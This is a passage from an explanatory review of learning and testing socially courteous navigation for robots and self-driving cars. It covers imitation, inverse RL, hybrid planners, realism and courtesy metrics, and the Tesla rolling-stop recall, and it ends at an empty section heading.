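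Kretzschmar and colleagues also ran the model on a robotic wheelchair. When two people walking side by side blocked a hallway, the wheelchair planned to pass on the right before either had stepped aside, and everyone got through. When another pedestrian insisted on the side the wheelchair had planned to use, it switched to the other side. These were individual demonstrations, without collision rates or ratings from the people involved.

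To compare planners numerically, the researchers replayed the movements of two pedestrians who had originally stepped aside for a third, and let a planner control the third. One of the planners was A*, a standard path search, which assumed that each pedestrian would keep the same speed and direction.

| Planner | Closest approach | Average speed | Time steps without a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
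| A*, planned distance of 0.2 m | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| A*, planned distance of 0.8 m | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

The IRL model kept almost as much distance as the cautious A* planner and moved twice as fast. However, the test favors a planner that relies on pedestrians to cooperate, because the replayed pedestrians had already made room for a person.

*Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, by Fahad, Chen and Guo, replaced the hand-chosen weighted sum with a neural network trained on a large public set of pedestrian recordings. IRL remains slow because the program has to find good behavior again each time it adjusts the cost. Baghi and Dudek (2021) worked on making it more efficient in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Direct imitation avoids this repeated search because it doesn't learn a cost.

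### Better imitation from the same recordings

In *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) collected 11 hours of demonstrations with a small wheeled robot on a university campus, mostly between classes, when 5 to 30 people were typically around the robot. Plain behavior cloning on this data worked badly, so they kept the data and changed the training.

Three changes made the most difference. The first was to mirror every recording, which doubled the data. The second was to return every 50,000 training steps to the best network so far and move its weights 30 percent of the way towards those of a random network, which may help it keep learning. The third was to use the AdamW optimizer, which steadily shrinks the weights, separately from the rest of the update.

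Predicting three actions at a time gave a smaller gain, as did combining a choice of left, straight or right with a precise steering value. The part of the network that represents the planned path was also shrunk so that people would have more influence on the policy's actions.

In simulation, the success rate rose from 27.8 to 98.1 percent. The real robot made 24 runs with each method among four to six people:

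| Method | Successful runs | Collisions per metre | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 38% | 0.06 | 23.3 s |
| Cloning from an overhead image | 25% | 0.08 | 37.5 s |
| Full recipe | 79% | 0.01 | 28.2 s |

The study's headline result, a sixfold drop in collisions and a tripling of success, combines figures from two tests. The collision figure comes from the real robot, where success only doubled. Han and colleagues round the collision rates to two decimals, so the actual drop could be anywhere from about fourfold to thirteenfold. One collision every hundred metres is still far too many for a public building, even though most were light clips during a turn.

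The experiment shows that a poor cloned policy doesn't prove the data is bad, since the same recordings also produced a much better policy. A builder should therefore try mirroring, a different optimizer and longer training before collecting more demonstrations. More data can still help. In a separate simulation experiment, the improved method kept getting better as the dataset grew.

Mirroring can also erase a norm about which side to pass on. If people in the recordings pass on the right 80 percent of the time, they pass on the left 80 percent of the time in the mirrored copies, so both sides are equally common in the combined data. Chen, Everett and colleagues could mirror paths without losing the norm because their reward penalized passing on the wrong side. A clone has no such reward, so a builder who wants it to keep to one side can mirror only scenes without passing, or add the rule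 separately.

Han and colleagues measured success, collisions and time, but no social behavior. They left out distance to people because someone walking beside the robot can be close without being uncomfortable. That is a fair objection to using distance as a measure of courtesy, but their measures don't show whether the robot cut people off or made them wait.

Kartal, Kilic and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation*, measured both safety and personal space. Their method first trains a network to compress the positions of the robot and everyone around it into a short list of numbers. The network treats each person as a point in a graph and learns how much weight to give each connection. A second network then predicts the robot's whole path, rather than only the next step as plain cloning does. It predicts the crowd's future state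 at the same time, so it has to learn how the two are related.

The training data consisted of 160 demonstrations in a simulated warehouse, where a person steered the robot past, across and around four to seven pedestrians. The table gives averages per run. Intimate intrusions are approaches within 0.45 metres, and personal intrusions are approaches within 1.20 metres.

| Method | Intimate intrusions | Personal intrusions | Collisions | Reached goal |
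|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.26 | 1.38 | 0.12 | 88% |
| Diffusion policy | 0.20 | 1.31 | 0.07 | 91% |
| Cloning with the graph | 0.15 | 1.38 | 0.03 | 98% |
| Graph and whole-path training | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 98% |

The diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, had about 80 times as many parameters as the full method, but 160 demonstrations may be too few to train it.

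The graph alone cut collisions to a quarter but did not reduce intrusions into pedestrians' personal space. Those fell only with whole-path training, which probably helped the robot move aside earlier. A builder who measured only collisions would have seen no reason to add this training.

Kartal and colleagues then trained and tested the method on SCAND, a public dataset of robots that people steered around a university campus. In five-second replays, the robot's closest distance to a person averaged 1.28 metres with the full method, 1.10 with plain cloning, and 1.39 with the human operators. The recorded pedestrians couldn't react to the robot, and the simulated ones followed the social force model. The method has not yet been tested among real people.

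### What a demonstration records

A recording of a person steering a robot through a crowd shows how the robot moves and how people react to it. Han and colleagues encountered pedestrians who deliberately blocked their robot and groups who walked beside it, which people seldom do to a stranger on foot.

The operator also has information that the robot lacks. A turned shoulder may tell the operator that someone is about to step aside, while the robot's input contains only positions. The clone's training data then shows the robot waiting on one occasion and going on another, with nothing in the input to explain the difference. Han and colleagues suggest virtual reality goggles that limit the operator's view to what the robot observes.

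Such a dataset can include movement that the operator did not control. In Han and colleagues' recordings, an automatic controller followed the planned path and the operator took over when necessary. The controller's ordinary path-following accounts for 73 percent of the data, so only about three of the 11 hours show a person's decisions about how to move around others. A dataset may also reflect the manners of very few people. Only four operators recorded all of SCAND, for example.

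A pedestrian's path shows how people move when no robot is involved. *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* introduced a dataset of such paths in 2023, with more than 20 hours of recordings from sensors worn on a pedestrian's head. Its creators hoped robots could learn from it but, as Han and colleagues point out, did not test whether they could.

Transferring pedestrians' recorded behavior to a robot is difficult because the people in the recordings were reacting to another person, who could sidestep, turn sideways or make eye contact. Suppose two people normally move 20 cm each to get past one another, and a robot copies this by moving 20 cm. If the person it meets is wary of robots and moves 40 cm, the robot has caused an inconvenience that doesn't appear in the recordings. A person who expects the robot to do all the dodging will need it to move more than 20 cm.

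Pedestrian recordings are therefore more useful for predicting what people will do and learning what they care about than for teaching a robot exactly how to move. Demonstrations in which an operator steers the robot are better suited to that. Kretzschmar and colleagues' method can learn from either, so an operator can teach the robot to behave differently from a pedestrian.

### Switching between a planner and a clone

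Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, asked how often a robot needs to learn from people. They tested four conventional planners on the situations in SCAND's 8.7 hours of recordings and compared each planned path with the human operator's. The best planner was, surprisingly, the only one with no special treatment of people. It stayed within a metre of the operator's path in more than 80 percent of situations.

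This figure probably overstates the planner's courtesy. The comparison uses the largest gap between the two paths and ignores timing, so a robot that cuts in front of someone can match an operator who waited and then took the same route. The one-metre limit is also loose. If a robot can pass someone by shifting 40 cm to either side, the left and right paths are at most 80 cm apart, so passing on the wrong side still counts as a match.

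In roughly 5 percent of situations, the planners strayed more than 3 metres from the human path. Many of these situations required social understanding, such as approaching a waiting line carefully and expecting people to make room.

A clone trained on SCAND matched the operators better than the planner did on similar scenes, but did much worse on new scenes that Raj and colleagues staged in a laboratory. They therefore trained a classifier to predict when the planner's path would differ too much from a person's. The robot follows the planner unless the classifier predicts a mismatch, in which case it switches to a clone trained only on situations that the planner handled badly. In both sets of recordings, the combination did about as well as the better of its two parts.

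Cao and colleagues' driving controller also switches between policies, but it selects whichever earns more reward. The classifier selects based on how closely the movement resembles people's, so it does not favor a pushy movement for being faster.

Raj and colleagues tested a wheeled and a legged robot, with ten people in each type of encounter. Participants answered questions about whether the robot made room, got in their way or kept a comfortable distance. Higher average scores are better.

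| Robot and encounter | Planner | Clone | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Wheeled, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Wheeled, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Legged, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Legged, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Legged, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The switching robot scored highest in four of the six cases and close to the best in the other two. In the wheeled robot's head-on encounters, the clone steered the robot aside early, and the planner then took it to its goal. With the clone alone, the wheeled robot often failed to reach its goal, or the researchers had to step in to prevent a collision.

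The study measured social behavior but did not report collision rates, so its evidence on safety is indirect. The robots also needed hand-tuned rules. One required the classifier's output to persist before the robot switched controllers, and another returned control to the planner whenever the robot came too close to an obstacle. If a person counts as an obstacle, the planner controls the robot during the closest part of every encounter, and the clone can help only before then.

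### Adding a learned correction

A robot can also keep a hand-designed objective and learn what the objective leaves out. *SELFI* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2024) did this with a robot that kept learning while driving among people. The robot started with a policy trained on 80 hours of recordings, which included more than 4,000 encounters between people and a robot. This policy maximized an objective, J, rather than copying human paths. J covers reaching the goal, avoiding obstacles, staying unobtrusive around pedestrians and moving smoothly.

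Many RL methods quickly destroy a good starting policy. They adjust it to please a critic, which at first knows nothing about the task. Hirose and colleagues avoid this by giving each action the value

Q = J + learned correction

The correction starts near zero, so the robot at first acts according to J. As the robot gains experience, the correction accounts for consequences that J predicts badly or leaves out.

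During this practice, the robot earned reward for moving towards its goal. It lost 0.3 for a collision or an uneven floor, and 0.1 for each step it was too close to a person. The robot then drove 15 laps under each method, in three environments with planned encounters. The table gives averages per lap.

| Method | Time too close to people | Collisions with people | Takeovers by an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
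| Conventional planner | 21.5 s | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| Learned adjustments to the starting policy's actions | 28.7 s | 3.20 | 2.07 |
| Starting policy with fine-tuning | 18.0 s | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| J with a learned correction | 8.0 s | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The study measured safety and social behavior on a real robot, and both improved after at most two hours of practice. The distance and collision results partly reflect what the reward penalized, but twelve people also rated the robots on nine questions, and the robot with the learned correction scored significantly better on four.

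The robot still collided with people at a rate of three times in 15 laps. This may be partly because the penalty for hitting someone was only 0.1 larger than the penalty for crossing an uneven mat. Hirose and colleagues did not tune these values. A builder should set a much larger penalty for contact with a person, and check that it doesn't make the robot freeze.

Unlike a human anchor, J doesn't limit how far the policy can move from its starting behavior. Suppose J assigns 0.6 to a wide pass and 0.5 to a close one. If the wide pass crosses a mat that carries a penalty of 0.3, the correction lowers its value to 0.3, and the robot passes close instead. A builder could replace part of J with a cost function that IRL has learned from pedestrians, but a large enough correction would override that too.

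### Refining a pretrained model with a social reward

Newer systems often learn by imitation first and then continue with RL. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) describes a diffusion policy that learns common collision-avoidance behaviors from demonstrations and then trains further with PPO. This gives RL a competent starting policy, but doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay as courteous as the demonstrators.

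Suppose a clone passes on the right 80 percent of the time, and in the earlier scene passing on the left earns 0.83 while passing on the right earns 0.80. With enough further training on that reward, it would always pass on the left. With a penalty on KL(policy, anchor) weighted at 0.05, where the anchor is the original clone, it would pass on the left only 31 percent of the time.

*SocialNav* (2025) describes a navigation foundation model, a large model trained on varied data so that it can work in many places. The model first learns by imitation from a dataset of 7 million samples, which includes internet videos, simulations, recordings from real robots and written explanations of social situations. The model is then trained with RL, with an explicit reward for socially compliant paths. This stage uses a form of GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the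 better ones more likely.

The paper reports a 38 percent gain in success and a 46 percent gain in social compliance over the previous best method. These figures combine the effects of the data, the model and the social reward. A builder could find out what the reward contributes by comparing the same model before and after RL, using a measure of courtesy that the reward didn't include.

A foundation model can also keep learning where it is deployed. In *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild*, Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine (2025) pretrain a model with RL on stored data, then let the robot learn from its own trips to navigate better in that location. Such a robot could also learn which people reliably get out of its way, so a builder would need to include courtesy in what it learns from.

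Pretraining data sometimes comes from simulators instead of people. *Integrating Offline Pre-Training with Online Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses simulator recordings in which the robot keeps a safety margin of only 0.02 metres. A policy pretrained on these recordings can learn to steer through a crowd, but it can't learn how much room people like.

Some systems improve social behavior without demonstrations. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) use RL to train a robot on raw laser scans while also teaching it to estimate where people are and how they are moving. They found that learning the two tasks together improved social behavior, and ran the system both in simulation and on a real robot. Some rudeness may therefore come from poor perception, which a social reward alone can't fix.

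### Choosing a design

These studies use different robots, crowds and measures, so their numbers don't establish which method is best. Kabir and Mysorewala call the lack of standard social measures a major obstacle and expect progress to come from combining approaches. The choice of method depends mainly on what a builder already has and how much harm a mistake could do.

If a builder has a reliable planner and a few hours of steered demonstrations, the safest way to start is to switch between the planner and a clone trained on those demonstrations, particularly in a hospital or with a heavy robot. The planner handles ordinary movement, and the builder can inspect the situations in which the clone takes over. A separate emergency stop should work whichever is in control.

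**If there are many steered demonstrations but no realistic simulator,** imitation with an improved training recipe makes better use of the data than RL among unrealistic pedestrians. The robot still needs a planner or a stopping rule to prevent collisions, since even the best cloned policy on the campus hit people.

When a builder has recordings of pedestrians but none of the robot, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can estimate what people care about and predict where they will go. The builder still needs at least a small trial with the real robot to find out whether people make as much room for it as they do for each other.

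A simulator with believable pedestrians makes it practical to pretrain a robot on human paths and then train it with RL, using a social reward or a human anchor to protect the demonstrated habits. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) makes the robot invisible to simulated pedestrians so that it can't learn to force them aside. For dense crowds, however, a mixture of attentive and inattentive pedestrians is more suitable.

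If a robot is light and slow and can practice on site, a learned correction can adapt it to a particular building within hours. The robot tries slightly random actions while it learns and will make mistakes around people, so this design needs an operator who can intervene and volunteers who have agreed to take part. The design is a poor choice for a crowded ward or a robot heavy enough to injure someone.

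## Testing safety and human-likeness together

Builders usually report a planner's collision rate, and sometimes a realism score. Neither measures how much the planner inconvenienced the person in the next lane, so a test of courtesy has to measure that too. The test needs scenes in which the planner can inconvenience its partners, and partners who can react to what it does. The tester varies the partners, measures safety, human-likeness and inconvenience separately, and then looks at the runs in which the planner does well on one measure and poorly on another.

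### Scenes in which somebody has to give way

In most recorded traffic, nobody has to give way. Counting crossing paths is one way to find scenes where someone does, and Cornelisse and colleagues used it to pick their 200 difficult scenes.

This method needs two changes to test courtesy. The count can exclude lane changes by leaving out paths that meet at a shallow angle, but that setting could also remove merges, so a tester would need to adjust it. The count also doesn't depend on when cars arrive, so it includes cars that pass the same point seven seconds apart. A tester can require both cars to arrive within about three seconds of each other.

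Scenes can also come from human driving that gets a poor automatic score. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for recordings in which trained drivers scored badly for keeping to their lane or making progress. They found that the drivers often had a good reason, such as moving over slightly to pass a stopped vehicle or slowing down out of caution.

### Four kinds of partner

| Partner | Reaction when the robot cuts in | Main distortion |
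|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver (log replay) | None | More aggressive than real drivers |
| Rule-based driver | Brakes for the car ahead | More accommodating than real drivers |
| Copy of the policy | Whatever the policy learned | Shares conventions that people may not |
| Real person | Brakes, holds speed or moves over | Few runs, and only at safe speeds |

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the first two distortions. Replayed drivers never leave their recorded route, whatever happens in front of them, and drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model react too readily.

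Log replay can't show whether a person would have braked. Suppose a recorded driver went through a merge at a steady 14 m/s because the car alongside dropped back. The tested planner, driving that second car, instead cuts in 6 metres ahead at 10 m/s. The replayed car keeps its recorded speed and hits it 1.5 seconds later. A real driver might have braked, changed lanes or been looking at a phone, but the recording contains only the response to a car that dropped back. If the planner speeds up enough to avoid contact, the run counts as clean, even if a real driver would have braked in alarm.

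A tester can still calculate how hard the driver would have needed to brake. Reducing a closing speed v to zero within a gap g takes a constant deceleration of v²/(2g), which is 16/12, or 1.3 m/s², in this example. If the driver needs a second to react, the gap shrinks to 2 metres and the required deceleration rises to 4 m/s². The required deceleration is a useful warning sign, though it doesn't show what the driver would have done.

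Rule-based drivers brake in response to the planner, so the tester can measure how much they brake. A planner that collides often in log replay but rarely among rule-based drivers may be relying on others to brake.

Testing a policy alongside copies of itself can reveal other weaknesses. Cornelisse and colleagues tested an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. It collided in 4.4 percent of log-replay runs, and when it controlled every vehicle, 6.1 percent of the vehicles collided.

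Learned traffic is a possible compromise between recordings and simple rules. Chang and colleagues tested 38 planners in log replay, in traffic controlled by a large imitation model, and in traffic controlled by SPACER. The planners' log-replay scores agreed less with their scores in SPACER traffic than with their scores in the imitation model's traffic. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that SPACER's drivers react more. But erratic drivers would also lower the agreement, so the result needs a comparison with real people.

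### Collisions, fault and severity

The collision rate is the share of runs with any contact. Montali and colleagues point out that a car can get a rate of zero by never moving, so testers should also report completed trips. Testers who report an at-fault rate should include the total collision rate too, because the at-fault rate omits crashes in which the car cuts in and gets hit from behind.

Neither rate distinguishes a scrape from a serious crash. Cornelisse and colleagues measure severity by how much the impact changes the tested car's velocity:

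change in velocity = other's mass / (own mass + other's mass) × 1.1 × closing speed

The closing speed is how fast the two approach each other along the line between their centers. The factor of 1.1 allows for a slight rebound. If two 1,500 kg cars collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s, each one's velocity changes by 5.5 m/s.

This measure can seriously understate the severity of a collision with a pedestrian. If the same car hits a 75 kg person at 10 m/s, the car's velocity changes by only 0.5 m/s, about as much as in a minor parking-lot collision, while the person's changes by 10.5 m/s. Testers should calculate the change for both parties and report the larger one.

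### Path and pace

The simplest measure of human-likeness is the average displacement error, which is the distance between the tested car and the recorded driver at the same moment, averaged over the run. Cornelisse and colleagues also measure path and pace separately. The path error is the distance from the car to the nearest point on the driver's path. The pace error is how far that point is ahead of or behind the driver's position at that moment, measured along the path.

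A car that follows the same path as the human driver but runs one second ahead at 14 m/s has a displacement error of 14 metres, all of it in pace. A car that stays level with the human but drives in the next lane has an error of about 3.5 metres, all of it in path. Haste therefore causes mainly pace error, and swerving causes mainly path error.

Neither error accounts for other people. If the planner waits for a pedestrian whom the recorded driver ignored, it falls behind and its pace error grows. Displacement can also fail to reflect driving style. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an aggressive driver who overtakes a cyclist. A model that also overtakes, but a little faster or slower, has a larger error even though its style is the same. The researchers therefore asked people to compare the models' driving without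 telling them which model had produced it.

### The realism score

To score realism in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the tester simulates the same eight seconds 32 times and collects each road user's speeds, distances and other features in a histogram. The score is higher when the recorded values are more probable according to that histogram. It does not compare simulated and recorded positions directly. For example, the speed component is high if the recorded driver slowed to 5 m/s and the simulated driver often did too.

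Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists the current components:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- **Interactions:** collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision if speeds stay constant.
- **Map:** leaving the road, distance to its edge and, since 2025, running red lights.

The score is a weighted average of these components. In the original version, collisions and leaving the road each had twice the weight of any other component, and together they made up 36 percent of the score. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* analyzes a version in which those two made up half the score and the four motion components only 20 percent. A planner can therefore gain more by avoiding crashes than by moving like a person. No component links one driver's braking to another driver's maneuver.

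The score also doesn't account for timing. A car that brakes for two seconds to let someone in can get the same acceleration score as one that brakes for two seconds after cutting in.

Cornelisse tested how the score treats mistakes. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, 4.2 percent of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3 percent left the road. Nearly all the collisions must be labeling errors, because the recordings show normal driving. Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver who moved exactly like the recorded people but never collided or left the road. This driver scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

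The score counts at most one collision per run. In scenes without labeling errors, copies of the human recordings scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 runs lowered the score to 0.57, while adding a collision at every step of a single run hardly changed it.

Chang and colleagues found similar problems in SPACER's results. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot, while the simulated car continued straight along the road. Going straight was valid, but the car got a low map score because its path didn't match the recording. In other scenes, as in the earlier road-edge example, a car could score better by repeating a sensor error than by driving safely.

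A planner that always makes the same choice is also at a disadvantage. Montali and colleagues compared two versions of one model and found that the one producing 32 different futures scored 11 percent higher on realism than the one producing 32 identical futures. A planner that always yields can therefore score lower on realism if people yield only 80 percent of the time.

The realism score is a poor way to rank planners. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the imitation model had the highest score but more than twice the at-fault collision rate of the anchored policies. A low score can still serve as a warning, since random driving scored far below human driving in their test. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement and measuring yielding and accepted gaps directly. Testers should also score the human recordings on the same scenes, since the highest possible score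 varies between sets of scenes.

### Measuring inconvenience

A realism score compares the robot with a person in the same position, but courtesy depends on the effect on everyone else, so even a perfect score wouldn't measure it. A planner would score well for copying a recorded driver who cut in, though it would be just as rude, and would score lower for being more considerate than that driver.

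The courtesy term introduced earlier can serve as a measure even if the planner wasn't trained on it. The tester runs each scene twice with the same reactive partner, once with the planner and once with a reference, and compares the partner's costs. A simple version is added braking, which is the partner's hardest braking with the planner minus their hardest braking with the reference, or zero if the difference is negative.

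Added braking measures all the braking the robot caused if the reference is a road without the robot. If the reference is a human driver in the robot's place, added braking measures whether the robot was ruder than that person. The human driver also has to react, so the comparison with a human works best in a driving simulator or with a trusted driver model.

A tester who measures only the partner's added braking will miss cases where the partner swerves, changes lanes or is frightened but doesn't brake. The tester should also record the partner's steering, lost time and smallest gap. The results depend on how realistic the partner is, because a rule-based driver that is never distracted by a phone will make some rude merges seem harmless.

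### A scorecard for three planners

Suppose a tester runs three planners through 2,000 scenes each, in which the other road users react to the robot. In each set, 1,800 scenes are ordinary traffic and 200 are merges with a driver close behind. That driver has to brake 4 m/s² harder than without the robot if the planner cuts in, but doesn't have to brake if it drops back. Human drivers cut in 20 percent of the time in these merges.

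The overall score is the average of two numbers: the percentage of runs without an at-fault collision, and the realism score multiplied by 100.

| Measure | Reward only | Imitation only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Realism score | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| **Overall score** | **83.5** | **86.0** | **86.8** |
| Added braking, all scenes | 0.63 m/s² | 0.26 m/s² | 0.22 m/s² |
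| Added braking, ordinary traffic | 0.30 m/s² | 0.20 m/s² | 0.04 m/s² |
| Added braking, merges | 3.6 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| Merges in which it cuts in | 90% | 20% | 45% |

The combined planner has the best overall score and the fewest collisions. It also has the lowest added braking on average, because it drives smoothly in ordinary traffic. But it cuts in more than twice as often as people do, and each time the driver behind has to brake hard.

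The at-fault rate doesn't reveal rude merges because the other drivers brake in time. The realism score barely changes because these merges take up only a few seconds in a small share of the scenes. Even measuring added braking doesn't reveal the problem until the tester looks at merges separately.

The imitation planner merges as people do but causes eight times as many collisions as the combined planner. It makes sense to fix the combined planner, for example by adding a courtesy term or reducing the reward for progress, and then test it again.

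The number of merges matters too. The difference between 45 and 20 percent is clear with 200 merges per planner, but with only 20 it would be nine merges against four, which could easily be chance.

### Looking at the disagreements

Some runs do well on one measure and badly on another. Watching these runs is a better use of a tester's time than watching a random sample.

| Result | Possible explanation | What to check |
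|---|---|---|
| Low realism, but no collision or added braking | A valid choice that differs from the recording | Whether the car inconvenienced anyone in another way |
| High realism, but a collision or a car off the road | An error in the recording | The recorded path and the map |
| Hit from behind in log replay, but not among reactive drivers | The car was slow, or it cut in | Lane changes just before contact |
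| Safe and realistic, but high added braking | A rude maneuver that others make safe by braking | How often people do the same there |
| Large pace error, small path error | Haste, or waiting for somebody | Whether the car was ahead of the human or behind |

Disagreements are especially likely if the planner was trained on one of the scores. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studthe problem in the score used by NAVSIM, a benchmark of four-second driving plans. The score multiplies the results for at-fault collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. Everyone else in the scene follows a recording, so the planner can't lose points for making them brake.

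The original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the right direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that were nearly identical on every scored feature, but one path in each pair went the wrong way, for 8.8 metres on average. The average difference in score within a pair was 0.00002.

Training a planner to raise a score can worsen behavior that the score doesn't measure. After RL, one planner's score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but the share of scenes in which it kept properly to its lane fell from 86 to 80 percent. Another planner improved on both measures.

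If a builder trains a planner to reduce the extra braking it causes in other drivers, that measure becomes weaker evidence of courtesy, because the planner might learn to cut in just far enough ahead that the simulated driver doesn't brake. Builders should therefore keep at least one measure, such as the smallest gap or people's ratings, out of training.

### Do people agree with the scores?

Song and colleagues compared people's preferences with an extended version of the NAVSIM score. Even the recorded human drivers scored only 0.90 on the test scenes, mainly because they lost points on lane keeping and progress.

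The researchers then paired human paths with alternatives. In 503 pairs, the alternative made clearly more progress and both paths were perfect in every other respect, so the alternative always scored higher. The person who judged the pairs preferred the slower human path in 304 of them. The score therefore matched that person's preference only 40 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

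In another 663 pairs, one path stayed in its lane while the other left it to make more progress. The judge preferred the human path in 92 percent of these pairs, including some where the human left the lane and some where the human stayed in it. A fixed penalty for leaving the lane can't reproduce both preferences.

These figures don't show how often the score is wrong in ordinary traffic, because Song and colleagues chose difficult scenes and discarded pairs that were too close to judge. The paper's main author also made all the test judgments, and another driver might be less patient with a slow car.

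*DriveJudge* (2026) uses 862 pairs from this collection to check whether a metric gives the preferred path the higher score. A builder can apply the same check to added braking or any other measure of courtesy.

Ratings can also show how much better one path is than another. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult scenes, trained raters scored three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. They considered five aspects of the driving, including whether the car reacted in time. A planner then gets a score based on the rated path closest to its own. Song and colleagues object that without public grading rules, the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear.

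None of these raters was in the car that had to brake. The virtual-reality merge study described earlier is a better model for testing because its drivers reported how safe they felt during the encounter. A tester could repeat that study with a reward-only, an imitation-only and a combined planner, without telling the drivers which one they were facing. If drivers feel less safe in the merges with the most added braking, then added braking measures something that matters to them.

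### The same test in a crowd

A crowd test follows the same steps, with doorways, narrow corridors and crossing streams of people as the scenes. No single number measures all eight principles that Francis and colleagues list for these tests: safety, comfort, legibility (making the robot's intentions clear), politeness, social competency, understanding others, proactivity and suiting the context.

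Personal-space intrusion is the share of time the robot spends within a set distance of someone, such as 45 cm or 1.2 metres. It doesn't show why the two are close, so the tester should also record who moved closer. The calculation should include trips that ended in a collision.

Path disturbance measures how much the robot changes other people's walks. Suppose a simulated pedestrian walks 20 metres across a hall in 15.4 seconds without the robot, and 20.6 metres in 16.6 seconds with it. The disturbance is then 0.6 metres and 1.2 seconds. Unlike intrusion, this measure shows whether the robot left others to do the dodging, but it misses unease that doesn't change how a person walks. It is always zero with replayed pedestrians.

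Tests of safety and human-likeness depend heavily on the quality of the simulated pedestrians. In *NavIsaacLab*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) compare seven earlier benchmarks, of which one replays recorded paths and five use ORCA or the social force model. NavIsaacLab plans pedestrians' paths with a diffusion model and controls each pedestrian's joints, using 2,848 recordings of human motion. A robot can then react to which way someone's body is turned, a cue that is missing when pedestrians are simulated as moving circles.

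In tests, these pedestrians collided with each other at a rate of 7.8 percent, compared with 17.2 percent when the social force model planned their paths. Testers should measure this rate before adding the robot, so they don't attribute the simulator's errors to the robot. Even if the pedestrians walk like real people, they may not react to a robot as real people would, because the people in the recordings weren't responding to one.

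People who meet the real robot can rate things that distances don't capture, such as whether they could tell what it was about to do. In the SELFI experiment described earlier, the same robot did better on both the ratings and the automatic measures, but the two may not agree on subtler faults. A robot that hesitates in a doorway can keep a perfect distance and still leave the person opposite unsure who should go first, so the tester should ask that person as well as check the log.

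## Deciding which human habits to copy

A human driver is a useful standard for a robot only if that person drives well. Recordings of everyday traffic include speeding, rolling stops and cutting in, so the builder has to choose between copying average drivers, copying selected drivers, and requiring more courtesy than human drivers show.

### The average driver

Pedestrians and drivers predict what a car will do from what cars usually do, so a robot that drives like an average person causes few surprises. Copying the average driver also means the builder doesn't have to define good manners.

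Some common habits are dangerous, though. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead of a car that takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². From 50 km/h, the car stops just in time. From 55 km/h, a speed many people drive where the limit is 50, it reaches the pedestrian at about 27 km/h.

Averaging also erases rare acts of courtesy. Suppose one driver in ten stops to let a car out of a side street, and the other nine continue at 10 m/s. A network trained to predict a single speed with the smallest squared error predicts 9 m/s, which lets nobody out. A network that predicts probabilities can represent the 10 percent chance of stopping, but the car still never stops if the planner always picks the most likely action, as the robotic wheelchair did. A policy that samples from the probabilities stops one time in ten, but if its input doesn't show why the tenth driver stopped, it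 stops at random rather than when stopping would help most.

Averages also differ from place to place. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Phoenix where its cars operate, and 6.71 in San Francisco. Busier streets probably explain much of the gap, but a robot that only had to match local drivers could still injure people more than three times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Customs about who goes first vary too, so an anchor moved to a new city needs to be checked against local recordings.

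### A rolling stop that bothered nobody

Tesla once deliberately gave its cars a common human habit, the "rolling stop." *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a feature in the company's driver-assistance software that let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping.

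The feature worked only if the driver had switched it on, visibility was good, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. It also required that the car detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car came to a full stop.

The car rolled through stop signs only when it detected nobody it would inconvenience, but Motor Authority pointed out that rolling stops are illegal in most states. Tesla introduced the feature in October 2020, met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss it, and decided the day after the second meeting to disable it. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

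The objection to programming a car to roll through stop signs is that it copies the human habit without the judgment behind it. A person who does this has usually looked around and may know the corner well. A car relies on its sensors to check for people, and a full stop gives them more time to detect a cyclist behind a parked van. The software also repeats any misjudgment in every car that has it.

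### Choosing whom to learn from

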